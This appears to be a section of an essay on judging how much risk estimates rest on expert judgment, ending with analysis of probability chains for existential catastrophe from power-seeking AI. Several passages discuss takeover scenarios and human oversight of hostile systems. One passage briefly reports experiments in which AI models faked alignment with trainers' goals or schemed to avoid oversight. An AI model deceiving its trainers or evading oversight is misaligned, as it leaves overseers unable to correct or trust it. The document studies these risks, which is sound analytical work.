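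A risk model can mislead if it keeps experts' estimates of an attacker's choices fixed after defenses change. Suppose experts think an attacker will choose route A with a probability of 80% and route B with a probability of 20%. An attack succeeds 50% of the time by route A and 30% of the time by route B, so the overall chance of success is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 30%, or 46%. The government then guards route A, which cuts the chance of success there to 10%. If the model keeps the experts' 80% and 20%, the overall chance falls to 14%. But an attacker who notices the guards will switch to route B and succeed 30% of the time. The guards then reduce the chance of success by 16 percentage points, half the 32 points that the model predicts.

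The experts may have been right about the attacker's preferences at the time. The mistake was to treat those preferences as fixed, like a failure rate. Consulting more experts, or better calibrated ones, would not have corrected it, because nobody had asked them how the attacker would respond to the defender's move.

Singpurwalla suggests an adversarial decision tree, in which the defender's decision comes first, the opponent's response second and the outcome last. Experts give a probability for each response to each defense. He avoids standard game theory because of infinite regress, in which each side has to reason about what the other expects it to do. He also proposes modeling defenses in layers, so that an attacker has to get through several. Both changes make the tree larger and require more conditional probabilities, most of which have to come from the same experts. Dependence between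 the layers also matters. Three checkpoints that each stop 90% of attackers let through 1 in 1,000 if they work independently, but someone with a stolen staff pass might get through all three.

If the experts cannot say how readily attackers would switch routes, the analyst can still report a range. In the example, after the government guards route A, an attack's chance of success is 14% if nobody switches and 30% if everyone does. Guarding route A is worthwhile at either figure if it is cheap enough, and a government deciding whether to guard route B as well would know to investigate how readily attackers switch.

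## Ways to grade how much an estimate depends on judgment

The Reactor Safety Study drew on records of component failures, yet a different bell curve would have made its estimate for three control rods 500 times higher. The American bioterrorism assessment relied heavily on experts for its probabilities but combined them in an event tree, as a reactor study does. Both use a model and judgment, so the labels "model-based" and "judgment-based" do little to distinguish them.

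A scale seems more promising than two categories, and Narayanan and Kapoor already place coin tosses, car accidents, geopolitics and AI extinction on a single spectrum. But it is hard to rank asteroid impacts and elections on one scale. The estimated rate of 1 km asteroid impacts rests on excellent physics, though nobody alive will see enough of them to check it. Election forecasters have no trusted theory of how people will vote, but they find out on election night if they were wrong. Which estimate depends more on judgment changes with whether one asks what supports the number or how soon anyone could discover that it is wrong. One can also ask how much of the uncertainty in the result comes from inputs set by judgment, and an estimate can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

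### Strength of knowledge

Flage and colleagues write the probability of an event A as P(A|K), where the background knowledge K covers the data, models and assumptions used to estimate it. P(A|K₁) and P(A|K₂) can be equal even if K₁ contains reliable models and abundant data while K₂ contains strong assumptions and almost no data.

Aven (2010) imagines an analyst in the 1970s who gives a diver on offshore oil projects a 1% probability of health problems from diving over the next 30 years. The figure was reasonable because there were no strong signs of harm at the time, but many divers later became seriously ill. A reader who saw only the number could not distinguish it from a 1% based on decades of medical records.

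An estimate based on historical data can still depend on an assumption. In another of Aven's examples, maintenance staff on an oil installation use relevant records to give a leak a 10% probability. The managers worry that critical equipment is deteriorating, but the staff assume that a special maintenance program will deal with it. The 10% is a counted input, but it leaves out the deterioration that worries the managers.

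Aven's main case is a real liquefied natural gas plant near Stavanger, Norway, with neighbors less than a kilometer away. The operator's first risk assessment came before the engineering studies. A later assessment that included the engineering details gave a frequency 56 times higher for accidents that kill at least 100 people. The analysts also assumed that if a passing ship struck a tanker at the quay, the escaping gas would ignite immediately, so they did not study how a gas cloud might drift toward the public. A critic, Jan Erik Vinnem, found no explanation of how the cold, heavy gas would ignite immediately.

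Aven's simplified event tree for the plant, which uses illustrative numbers, shows how much such an assumption can change an estimate. Gas escapes with a probability of 0.5%. It ignites immediately 30% of the time, which harms nobody outside the plant. In 20% of the remaining cases, it ignites later and kills five or ten people. The probability of at least one death is therefore 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.2, or 7 in 10,000. If the analyst assumes that escaping gas always ignites immediately, the probability is zero.

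To grade K, Flage and colleagues use four conditions.

| | Knowledge is weak if any of these holds | Knowledge is strong if all of these hold |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | They simplify strongly | They are very reasonable |
| Data | Missing or unreliable | Plentiful and reliable |
| Experts | They disagree | They broadly agree |
| Phenomena | Poorly understood, with no models or bad ones | Well understood, with models of known accuracy |

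Everything in between counts as medium. Estimates of AI risk would probably start out as weak. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the lack of historical data and how developers build these systems. An optimization procedure sets billions of numbers inside the system, so developers have no blueprint from which to predict its behavior.

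The scheme distinguishes poorly among weak estimates, because a single weak condition puts an estimate in the lowest class. A reactor study whose experts disagree about one valve is therefore classed with a guess about human extinction. Flage and colleagues partly correct for this by asking how much the result would change if an assumption were wrong. They call an assumption critical only if its support is weak and a departure from it would significantly raise the risk.

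They also classify estimates by both the strength of knowledge and how many people share the probability: one analyst, a group of experts, or a broader public. They do not rank the combinations, because a decision maker may sometimes want one analyst's candid view. Where people disagree on a single number, they may still agree on a range. Suppose engineers accept the formula for joint failure of the two backup pumps but put the share of failures with a common cause anywhere from 1% to 20%. They can then agree that both pumps fail between 2 and 21 times in 10,000 demands. This range depends less on any one engineer's opinion, but its upper end is about ten times its lower end.

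The two sides of this matrix overlap because agreement among experts is also one of the conditions for strong knowledge. This is a weakness, since experts who share a mistake will agree, and their agreement would improve the grade.

A numerical alternative is to measure how far one new observation would move the estimate. Flage and colleagues mention the statistician Dennis Lindley's suggestion to write one person's 50% as 1/2 and another's as 100/200. If the numbers stand for successes and trials, one more success moves the first to 2/3 and the second only to 101/201, or 50.2%. This works well for valves and coins, which can be tested repeatedly, but an event that can happen only once has no next trial to add to the fraction.

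### Six levels of treatment

Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, grades risk analyses on six levels, from 0 to 5, by how they treat uncertainty. At level 0 the analyst only identifies hazards. Level 1 uses the worst case, level 2 a plausible upper bound and level 3 a best estimate. Level 4 produces a single risk curve. Level 5 produces a family of curves to show uncertainty about the curve itself, as Kaplan and Garrick recommend. Because the full treatment is complex and costly, she also discusses when it is worth doing.

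The levels can produce very different results for the same plant. Abrahamsson (2002) applied several methods to a simplified ammonia store in *Uncertainty in Quantitative Risk Analysis*. For the gas concentration at one nearby point, the worst case was almost four times the 95th percentile from a Monte Carlo simulation. This kind of simulation repeats the calculation thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from their distributions. He then ran a two-stage version that produced 40 curves, each from 10,000 repetitions.

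This is a level 5 analysis, but the distance between the 40 curves came from a judgment. Abrahamsson multiplied the output of each of two physical models by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5 to represent possible model error. He notes that the real error could be much larger, since tests of hazardous gas models have found discrepancies of up to a factor of ten. A high level therefore shows that the analyst has displayed the uncertainty in detail, not that the inputs are good, since an analyst could reach level 5 using only guesses.

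### Sensitivity to the judged inputs

The number of judged inputs in a model is a poor guide to their importance. Suppose an estimate R is the product of three independent inputs, two counted and one judged. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the variances of independent quantities add:

ln R = ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃

Var(ln R) = Var(ln x₁) + Var(ln x₂) + Var(ln x₃)

Say that an input is uncertain by a factor of k if the analyst's 90% range runs from the best estimate divided by k to the best estimate times k. If the inputs have log-normal distributions, each variance is proportional to (ln k)², so input i supplies this share of the total:

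shareᵢ = (ln kᵢ)² / Σⱼ (ln kⱼ)²

| Input | Uncertain by a factor of | (ln k)² | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted | 1.5 | 0.16 | 1.4% |
| Counted | 1.5 | 0.16 | 1.4% |
| Judged | 30 | 11.57 | 97.2% |

Two of the three inputs are counted from data, but the judged one supplies about 97% of the variance. The product is uncertain by a factor of about 31.5, and measuring both counted inputs perfectly would only lower that to 30. Adding more counted inputs would hardly improve the model's grade either. With nine instead of two, the judged input would still supply 89% of the variance.

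The ammonia store gave a similar result. For one type of release in one type of weather, Abrahamsson ranked five uncertain inputs by their correlation with the risk of death at a nearby point. The release frequency had a correlation of about 0.96 in absolute value, and the next input, exposure time, had 0.17. Squared, these correlations correspond to roughly 92% and 3% of the variance. He concludes that an analyst who wanted a narrower result should work on the release frequency, for instance by collecting more data, but this advice is useful only for inputs that can be counted.

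The simple formula fails if the inputs are not independent. Suppose the same expert supplies two inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 5. Their product is uncertain by a factor of about 10 if the expert's errors are unrelated, but by a factor of 25 if a tendency to pessimism affects both equally. An analyst who assumed independence would understate how much the estimate depends on judgment.

A more serious weakness is that the shares depend on how much uncertainty people state. If the expert in the three-input example were overconfident and claimed a factor of 1.5 instead of 30, each input would supply a third of the variance. The expert's overconfidence would improve the model's grade by making the model appear to rest mainly on data.

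An uncertainty calculation can leave out choices about the model's structure. Aven points out that analysts usually give distributions to only a few parameters. In his gas plant example, those distributions produce a range of about 2 to 16 in 10,000 for the chance of a fatal accident, but the analysis takes the event tree as given. Abrahamsson cites a European exercise in which several teams analyzed the same facility and got very different results because they chose different methods, models and assumptions.

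A partial remedy is to consider how much analysts disagree as well as the range each one states. For example, the two analysts with different priors gave estimates for a rare accident that still differed by a factor of 39 after 800 plant-years of records. But comparing analysts only catches errors they do not share, so it also helps to know whether the experts' past ranges were right.

### Scoring experts on questions with known answers

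The economist Frank Knight suggested in 1921 that, when there were no similar cases to consult, one could assess a businessman's judgment by looking at his other decisions across all sorts of situations. The reference class would then consist of one person's judgments. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, sees this as an early version of his own method, which treats an expert as a measuring instrument that analysts should first test on known quantities.

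Each expert answers calibration questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the true answers or will soon learn them. For each quantity, the expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which the expert has in effect given probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall into the intervals in about those proportions. A statistical test gives a p-value, roughly the probability of a mismatch at least this large if the expert's probabilities were right. Cooke uses the p-value to score accuracy, not to reject experts outright.

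An expert could keep that score high by giving very wide ranges, so the method also scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. The two scores together set the expert's weight when the analyst combines everyone's answers.

Experts can score very differently on this test. Thirteen information security specialists answered ten questions about attack rates on computer systems. The best performer's 90% ranges contained the true answer for nine of the questions, and the worst performer's for only one. Their p-values were 0.314 and 0.000000054, a ratio of almost six million.

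The weights can also change a conclusion. In 2012, twelve experts estimated how much melting in Greenland would raise the sea by 2100, and their 95th percentiles ranged from 15 cm to 120 cm. Combining the experts with equal weights gives a 95th percentile of about 80 cm, while weighting them by performance gives about 30 cm. In other studies, analysts weighted experts by reputation, measured by how often other researchers cited them. The results were about as good as with equal weights and worse than with performance weights.

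Scoring a combination on the same questions that set its weights would inflate its score, so researchers have tried cross-validation, in which some questions set the weights and others test them. The most extensive study Cooke reports covered 62 expert panels. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 45 of them, and on average their score was 2.46 times as high. If the two methods were equally good and the panels independent, a result that lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand trials.

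Earlier tests were less favorable. One covered 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, a result that chance alone would match or beat about one time in five. Another covered 40 studies and found no significant difference. Cooke objects that these tests left out one question at a time. If an expert did badly on the omitted question, leaving it out raises that expert's weight in the combination used to predict its answer. The objection is fair, and the larger study avoids the problem by testing every possible split of the questions. On balance the evidence favors weighting by performance, though not in every panel.

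Touzet and colleagues want AI risk modelers to use structured elicitation with this kind of calibration, which would expose experts whose ranges are far too narrow. But it cannot check the answers to the questions that matter most, since in most of Cooke's studies the quantity of interest was not observable in time for the decision. Ten calibration questions also provide almost no information about how well experts estimate probabilities of 1% or less. An expert who calls something a 1-in-a-million event might be wrong by a factor of a thousand and still do well on a test of 90% ranges.

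### Detecting inflated forecasts of rare events

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and calls a systematic overestimate of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". In its thought experiment, forecaster G matches the perfect forecaster F except that G never goes below 1%. Its figures for how many forecasts it would take to tell them apart, a hundred million under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score, assume that F and G forecast different sets of events, which makes the comparison very noisy. Across all events, F's average lead under the logarithmic score is only about 0.000025 per forecast, while chance differences in which events each forecaster faced and how they turned out move the scores by about 0.3.

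Now let both forecast the same events. Above 1% they give identical probabilities and get identical scores, so all of that luck cancels. Only events with a true probability p below the floor ε = 0.01 matter. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If the event does not happen, F gains ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − ε) on G, or about ε − p. If it does happen, F loses ln(ε/p). Averaging over values of p spread evenly between 0 and ε gives

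- F's mean lead per event ≈ ε/4 = 0.0025
- variance of the lead per event ≈ ε/4 = 0.0025, a standard deviation of 0.05

After N such events, F's total lead averages 0.0025N, with a standard deviation of 0.05√N. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average lead is 1.645 standard deviations:

0.0025N = 1.645 × 0.05√N, so N ≈ 1,100

The bell-curve approximation is slightly inaccurate here because only five or six of those events would happen. A more exact calculation gives about 1,400. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in the original thought experiment, only one event in a hundred falls below the floor, so the total is roughly 100,000. The Brier score needs about 800 and 80,000 events, instead of a trillion.

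The table gives the number of forecasts needed under the logarithmic score, to the nearest power of ten.

| G's floor | Different events, any probability | Same events, any probability | Same events, all below the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1% | 100 million | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 trillion | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 10,000 trillion | 1 billion | 100,000 |

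Gross exaggeration is easier to catch than these figures suggest, because most of G's errors in the thought experiment are small. A typical event below the floor has a true probability of about 0.5%, which G doubles. If someone instead gives 1% to events whose true probability is 1 in a million, and none of 300 independent events occurs, that record is hard to reconcile with 1% even without a rival forecaster for comparison. At 1% each, the chance of no occurrences would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

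So "undetectable" is too strong for a floor of 1%, but much of the objection still holds. An overall score would still hide the habit, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, unless someone scored the unlikely events separately. Real forecasters also disagree about likely events, so luck on those events would not cancel as neatly as it does for F and G. The test needs many independent questions that resolve quickly, and a tournament with a few dozen unlikely events would not be enough. At a floor of 0.01%, the number of questions needed is again impractically large, so a track record will hardly ever show whether a forecaster can tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in a million.

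The calculation also does not address their objection that forecasting skill may not carry over to AI extinction. A thousand forecasts of unlikely coups and bankruptcies could show only that someone does not overestimate small political and financial risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules encourage inflated estimates. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. The best report under either score is the average, about 0.5%, as they acknowledge in a footnote. This is close to the higher figure, but it is inflated only if the forecaster gave that figure too much weight. If the weights are right, events of this sort will happen about 0.5% of the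 time.

### Whether a scale erases the difference

Someone could object that grading concedes too much to defenders of AI extinction estimates. If those estimates differ from estimates of turbine trips only in how much they depend on judgment, defenders can claim that they are the same kind of estimate as those used in engineering, and critics have no natural place to draw a line between them.

Dependence on judgment is a matter of degree, so any cutoff is arbitrary, but the degree affects what an analyst should do next. In the three-input example, increasing the uncertainty of the judged input from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 30 smoothly raises its share of the variance from 33% to 97%. At 33%, better measurements of the counted inputs would narrow the result noticeably. At 97%, they would be a waste of money, and the analyst should look for a theory, a test or a better expert.

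Using several measures means that some estimates have no overall rank. The table grades four estimates from earlier sections, and a few of its entries are debatable.

| Estimate | Strength of knowledge | Uncertainty due to judged inputs | Chance to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbine trips at a plant with a long record | Strong | Small | Every year |
| Frequency of 1 km asteroid impacts | Strong | Small | Asteroid counts, but no impacts |
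| Joint failure of two pumps, from separate records | Medium | Large | Slow, by pooling many plants |
| Human survival after a 10 km impact | Weak | Large | None in advance |

Election forecasts are hard to place in this order. They may rest on weaker knowledge than the pump estimate but be checkable much sooner, so reasonable people could rank either one higher. The estimate for turbine trips ranks above the one for human survival after a large impact however a reader weighs the measures, because it is better on all of them.

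## Chains of premises for AI catastrophe

Nobody can count past AI catastrophes or calculate their frequency from physics, so people who want a probability have borrowed the reactor analyst's method of splitting the event into steps. The most discussed attempt is Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It estimates the probability of an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070 caused by AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended.

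The systems in question have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand well enough what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". His argument has six premises, and he estimates each on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true. The probabilities then multiply, as they do along the branches of an event tree:

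P(catastrophe) = P(1) × P(2|1) × P(3|1,2) × … × P(6|1,…,5)

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | Judged |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Judged |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Judged |
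| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Judged |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Judged |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Judged |

The only probabilities Carlsmith calculates are the running products. For the first premise, he drew on Open Philanthropy's studies of AI progress, but he describes the 65% as his own subjective forecast. He says he has not thought very much about the sixth premise. He would add a percentage point or two to the total to account for catastrophes of this type that happen even if one of the premises is false.

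Carlsmith acknowledges that his central estimate of 5% is unstable, moving between about 1% and 10% with his mood and the considerations on his mind. His low-end and high-end values for the premises give totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the premises. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value (65% becomes 75%, 40% becomes 46%, and so on) is enough to double the total.

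### The same chain with other people's numbers

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to assign their own probabilities to the premises. Twelve of those listed in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gave an overall probability. Their estimates ranged from 0.00002% to above 77%, a ratio of nearly four million. Without the two highest and two lowest, the range is still 0.4% to 30%. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters.

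The table compares Carlsmith's figures with those of the nine reviewers who gave a number for every premise and with the superforecasters' final medians from May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Nine reviewers, lowest to highest | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible | 65% | 25% to 90% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 20% to 90% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1% to 80% | 58% |
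| 4. Trillion-dollar failures | 65% | 10% to 90% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5% to 95% | 5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% to 98% | 40% |

Unlike the totals alone, a table like this shows which premises people disagree about. The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest total, about 230,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Most of that gap comes from two premises. His figure is 400 times lower for alignment difficulty and 80 times lower for disempowerment. He is slightly more confident than Carlsmith that people will be able to build such systems by 2070.

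The superforecasters' disagreement with Carlsmith is narrower than their overall figure of 1% suggests. Multiplying their medians for the first four premises gives about a 10% chance that power-seeking AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, and Carlsmith's figures give 13.5%. But their medians for the last two premises imply a 2% chance (5% × 40%) that such damage leads to existential catastrophe, while Carlsmith's figures imply 38%. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith says the sixth premise, that human disempowerment would be a catastrophe, is largely a matter of ethics, which makes him less inclined to defer to forecasters on it. He is right that a record of predicting elections doesn't qualify someone to judge that question. But using his 95% for the sixth premise would only raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%,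 so the main dispute is over the fifth premise, whether people could stop AI systems that had already done enormous harm.

He did not move far toward the superforecasters, because their written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how much to trust their raw numbers on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. But he became somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

The chain can also be used to check whether forecasts are consistent. Multiplying the superforecasters' six medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave overall. Such a gap can arise even when every forecaster is consistent, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the individual products. Suppose three people judge two premises, and one says 20% and 90%, another 90% and 20%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, which gives a product of 4%, but the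 three people's own totals are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. An individual's numbers are easier to test because they involve no medians, and the person can be asked about any mismatch. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers, gave six figures whose product is about 44%, but put the overall risk at 65%. Either he thinks a third of the risk lies outside the chain, or one of his numbers does not fit the others.

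### How the layout of a chain affects the total

Splitting an event into steps may lower the probability people estimate for it. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy", and a commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* suspected that it had lowered Carlsmith's 5% estimate. People may avoid very high probabilities because they feel overconfident. If someone assigns 90% to each of ten premises that deserve 99%, the combined probability falls from about 90% to about 35%. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so give the later ones the lower probabilities they would have in today's world.

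Carlsmith accepts that both biases are possible. As a check, he regrouped the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. As he says, this is weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also points out that a short chain can hide necessary steps, which would raise the estimate.

Nate Soares, the reviewer who gave the highest total, thought the argument should instead list the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. If catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, each with a probability of 80% given the ones before, the risk of catastrophe is 26%. If survival requires six things to go right, with the same probabilities, the risk is 74%. Someone who assigns 80% to every step that seems likely will therefore get a low or a high risk depending on which list they are given.

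How an analyst averages several people's answers can matter just as much. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, used a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. The survey adapted Carlsmith's premises, asking what would happen once someone had invented artificial general intelligence, and separated systems that escape human control from systems that people deliberately use to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answers gives an 18.7% probability of catastrophe from an out-of-control system, but the essay's headline figure is 1.6%.

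To get it, the author used a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had developed to explain why we see no sign of alien civilizations. The author ran a Monte Carlo simulation 5,000 times, each time picking one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplying the answers together. A single low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers can't make up for it, because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. About half the runs therefore gave less than 3%, while about 5% gave 50% or more.

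The spread of results is informative, but the simulation did not lower the average. When the draws are independent, the arithmetic mean of the products should equal the product of the average answers, which is 18.7%. The 1.6% comes from summarizing the runs with a geometric mean. For n numbers, this is the nth root of their product, and it amounts to averaging orders of magnitude, so very small values pull it down strongly. (The author applied it to odds, the chance of catastrophe divided by the chance of none, and converted the result back into a probability.)

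A commenter objected that nobody should bet using the geometric mean. Suppose a coin toss decides whether you play a game that you win 1% of the time or one that you win 49% of the time. In the long run you will win 25% of your plays, the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet gains you $5 on average, but a player who believed the 9% would turn it down. The same commenter put the arithmetic mean of the essay's simulated risks at 9.65%. This differs from the 18.7%, but both are at least six times the headline figure.

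The geometric mean of odds is a defensible way to pool opinions on one question from several people with similar knowledge. The 42 survey answers are opinions of that kind, but each of the 5,000 products combines answers from different people. The author treats these products as possible worlds and concludes that we more likely than not live in one where the risk is below 3%. Averaging over possible worlds calls for the arithmetic mean, which is also how Kaplan and Garrick turn a curve of possible frequencies into a single probability. The author replied that the whole distribution matters more than any summary of it. That may be good advice for a funder deciding what to research, but it doesn't support 1.6% as the probability of catastrophe.

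Another problem, which the author acknowledges, is that the random mixing assumes answers to different questions are unrelated. If people who expect alignment to be hard also tend to expect that nobody could contain a misaligned system, the simulation breaks up their consistently high answers and so produces too few high totals.

### Multiplying the failures of survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

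- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Doom, on this model, requires all four to fail:

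P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | neither plateau) × P(oversight fails | the other three fail)

If each story has a 50% chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 66%. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence in the stories to rule out any significant risk. To get the risk below 1%, the optimist must give each story at least a 68% chance on average, and to get it below 0.1%, at least 82%. Even 68% is more demanding than it sounds for the last story, which requires people to be able to detect and disable hostile systems in a world where progress continued, nobody enforced a ban and alignment had failed. Whatever caused the earlier failures, such as a reckless race between companies, would probably damage oversight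 too.

The formula has the same form as Carlsmith's, since both multiply conditional probabilities of steps toward disaster. Carlsmith's product can understate the risk, because the catastrophe has happened if all six of his premises are true, but it could also happen without them. The survival model's product can overstate the risk, because doom requires all four stories to fail, but humanity might still survive in some fifth way.

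The philosopher Leonard Dung makes this objection in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*. His example is a world with many superhuman systems, most of them out of human control, where each one stops the others from taking over. No plateau has occurred, the systems are not aligned, and humans are not overseeing them. Cappelen and colleagues would count this as oversight, but Dung replies that, whatever the label, an estimator who never thought about such a world will have set the probability of oversight too low. He adds that an "everything else" story does not solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of a category without some idea of what is in it.

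A 1978 experiment by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein supports him. They showed people a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. People who saw the full tree attributed about 47% of failures to three of the branches plus "all other problems". Other people saw the tree without those three branches, so they should have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. If people overlook missing ways to survive as easily as they overlooked missing branches such as the ignition system, adding an "other" line would correct only a small part of the error.

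Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their model gives an upper bound on the risk, and they are willing to add a fifth story about rival systems. If that story had a 20% chance of holding once the others had failed, the 6% in the example would drop to 5%. They doubt that the overestimate is large in practice. A list of reasons why a friend might skip your party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, may miss one but still covers most cases. This comparison does little to show that their own list covers most cases, because people know why guests skip parties from having seen it happen many times, and nobody has yet seen a civilization survive the arrival of superhuman AI.

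Dung suggests combining the two methods, using destruction stories to set a lower bound on the risk and survival stories to set an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong. But the bounds hold only if the judged probabilities behind them are right, and both methods must describe the same event. Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years, while Carlsmith's chain stops at 2070. Cappelen and colleagues also exclude a future in which AI systems hold political control but leave people free in their personal lives, which might count as a catastrophe under Carlsmith's chain.

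### Forecasts without a chain

Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast human extinction from AI directly rather than through a chain of premises. The AI experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. That gap is no wider than the one between people who filled in Carlsmith's chain, so these figures don't suggest that decomposition reduces disagreement. Discussion didn't reduce it much either. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* notes that few participants changed their minds during the tournament, even though they could earn money by persuading others. One participant later wrote, in a comment on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters, that their own subgroup hardly argued and that most superforecasters had not engaged with the arguments in any depth. If that was common, the persistent gap is weaker evidence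 that discussion cannot resolve the disagreement.

The tournament also asked about a lesser disaster, in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| By | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 35 |
| 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 7 |
| 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

The two groups are much closer over long periods than over short ones, so part of their disagreement is about when rather than whether. A later study by the same institute, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, also found that disagreement between a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics shrank over longer horizons. The researchers also asked which future developments each group would find most informative. The worried group ranked progress on alignment highest, and the sceptics ranked the development of lethal technologies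 and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI. Evidence that resolves one group's uncertainty may therefore leave the other group's view unchanged. Two people can assign 40% and 5% to the same premise and need different evidence to change their minds, so a chain of premises shows where they disagree but not why.

### Whether decomposition makes estimates more accurate

Decomposition should help when people know more about the parts than about the whole. Few people could say how many diapers a country uses in a year, but many could make a reasonable guess at the number of babies and how many diapers each one needs. Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong tested this in 1994 with 280 people and ten estimation problems. Splitting a problem improved accuracy when the answer was an extreme and very uncertain quantity, but it often made estimates worse for other problems.

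These experiments may not show that splitting up the risk of AI catastrophe helps, even though that risk is uncertain. Their problems had answers that someone could look up, and they mostly involved ordinary quantities, not the probability of one unprecedented event given another. People also probably don't know the later parts of Carlsmith's chain any better than the whole. They have watched AI systems improve for years, which helps with the first premise, but they have never seen a system that had caused a trillion dollars of damage try to take more power.

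The survey behind *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* compared the two methods on the same people. Respondents put the overall risk at 23.2% on average when asked directly, while the chain gave 18.7%. For the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 39.1% and 29.6%. The chain gave the lower figure in both cases, as Yudkowsky would predict, but multiplying averages can also produce this gap when people's answers to different questions are correlated. The survey cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

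A chain of premises does at least let readers see which step a finding supports. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023), for example, matches its claims on matters such as misalignment and power-seeking to Carlsmith's premises. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models pretended to share their trainers' goals, or schemed to avoid oversight, as reasons to expect alignment to fail. These findings bear on the alignment story and hardly at all on the technical plateau. Analysts can use Bayes' theorem to revise a pump's failure rate from a count of failures, but no rule determines whether one of these experiments should change the probability by one percentage point or thirty, so somebody has to decide.

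These chains do badly on the three measures from the previous section. The knowledge behind them is weak, since experts disagree widely and nobody has a tested theory of how such systems would behave. Every input is a judgment, so judgment supplies all of the uncertainty. Some premises are easier to check than others. It will become clear whether anyone can build APS systems, and a trillion dollars of damage would be hard to miss, though people might argue over its cause. The third premise, which compares the difficulty of building two kinds of system, is much harder to settle, and Carlsmith warns that none of his premises is precise enough for a prediction market. The fifth could be checked only when it was too late to use the answer.

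The early premises still matter, because once one is settled, the author's remaining figures imply a new total. If the first premise came true and Carlsmith kept his other figures from 2021, his estimate would rise from 5% to 8%. If the first four came true, it would rise to 38%, while the corresponding estimate from the superforecasters' medians would be 2%.

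## Models of AI misuse that use measured inputs

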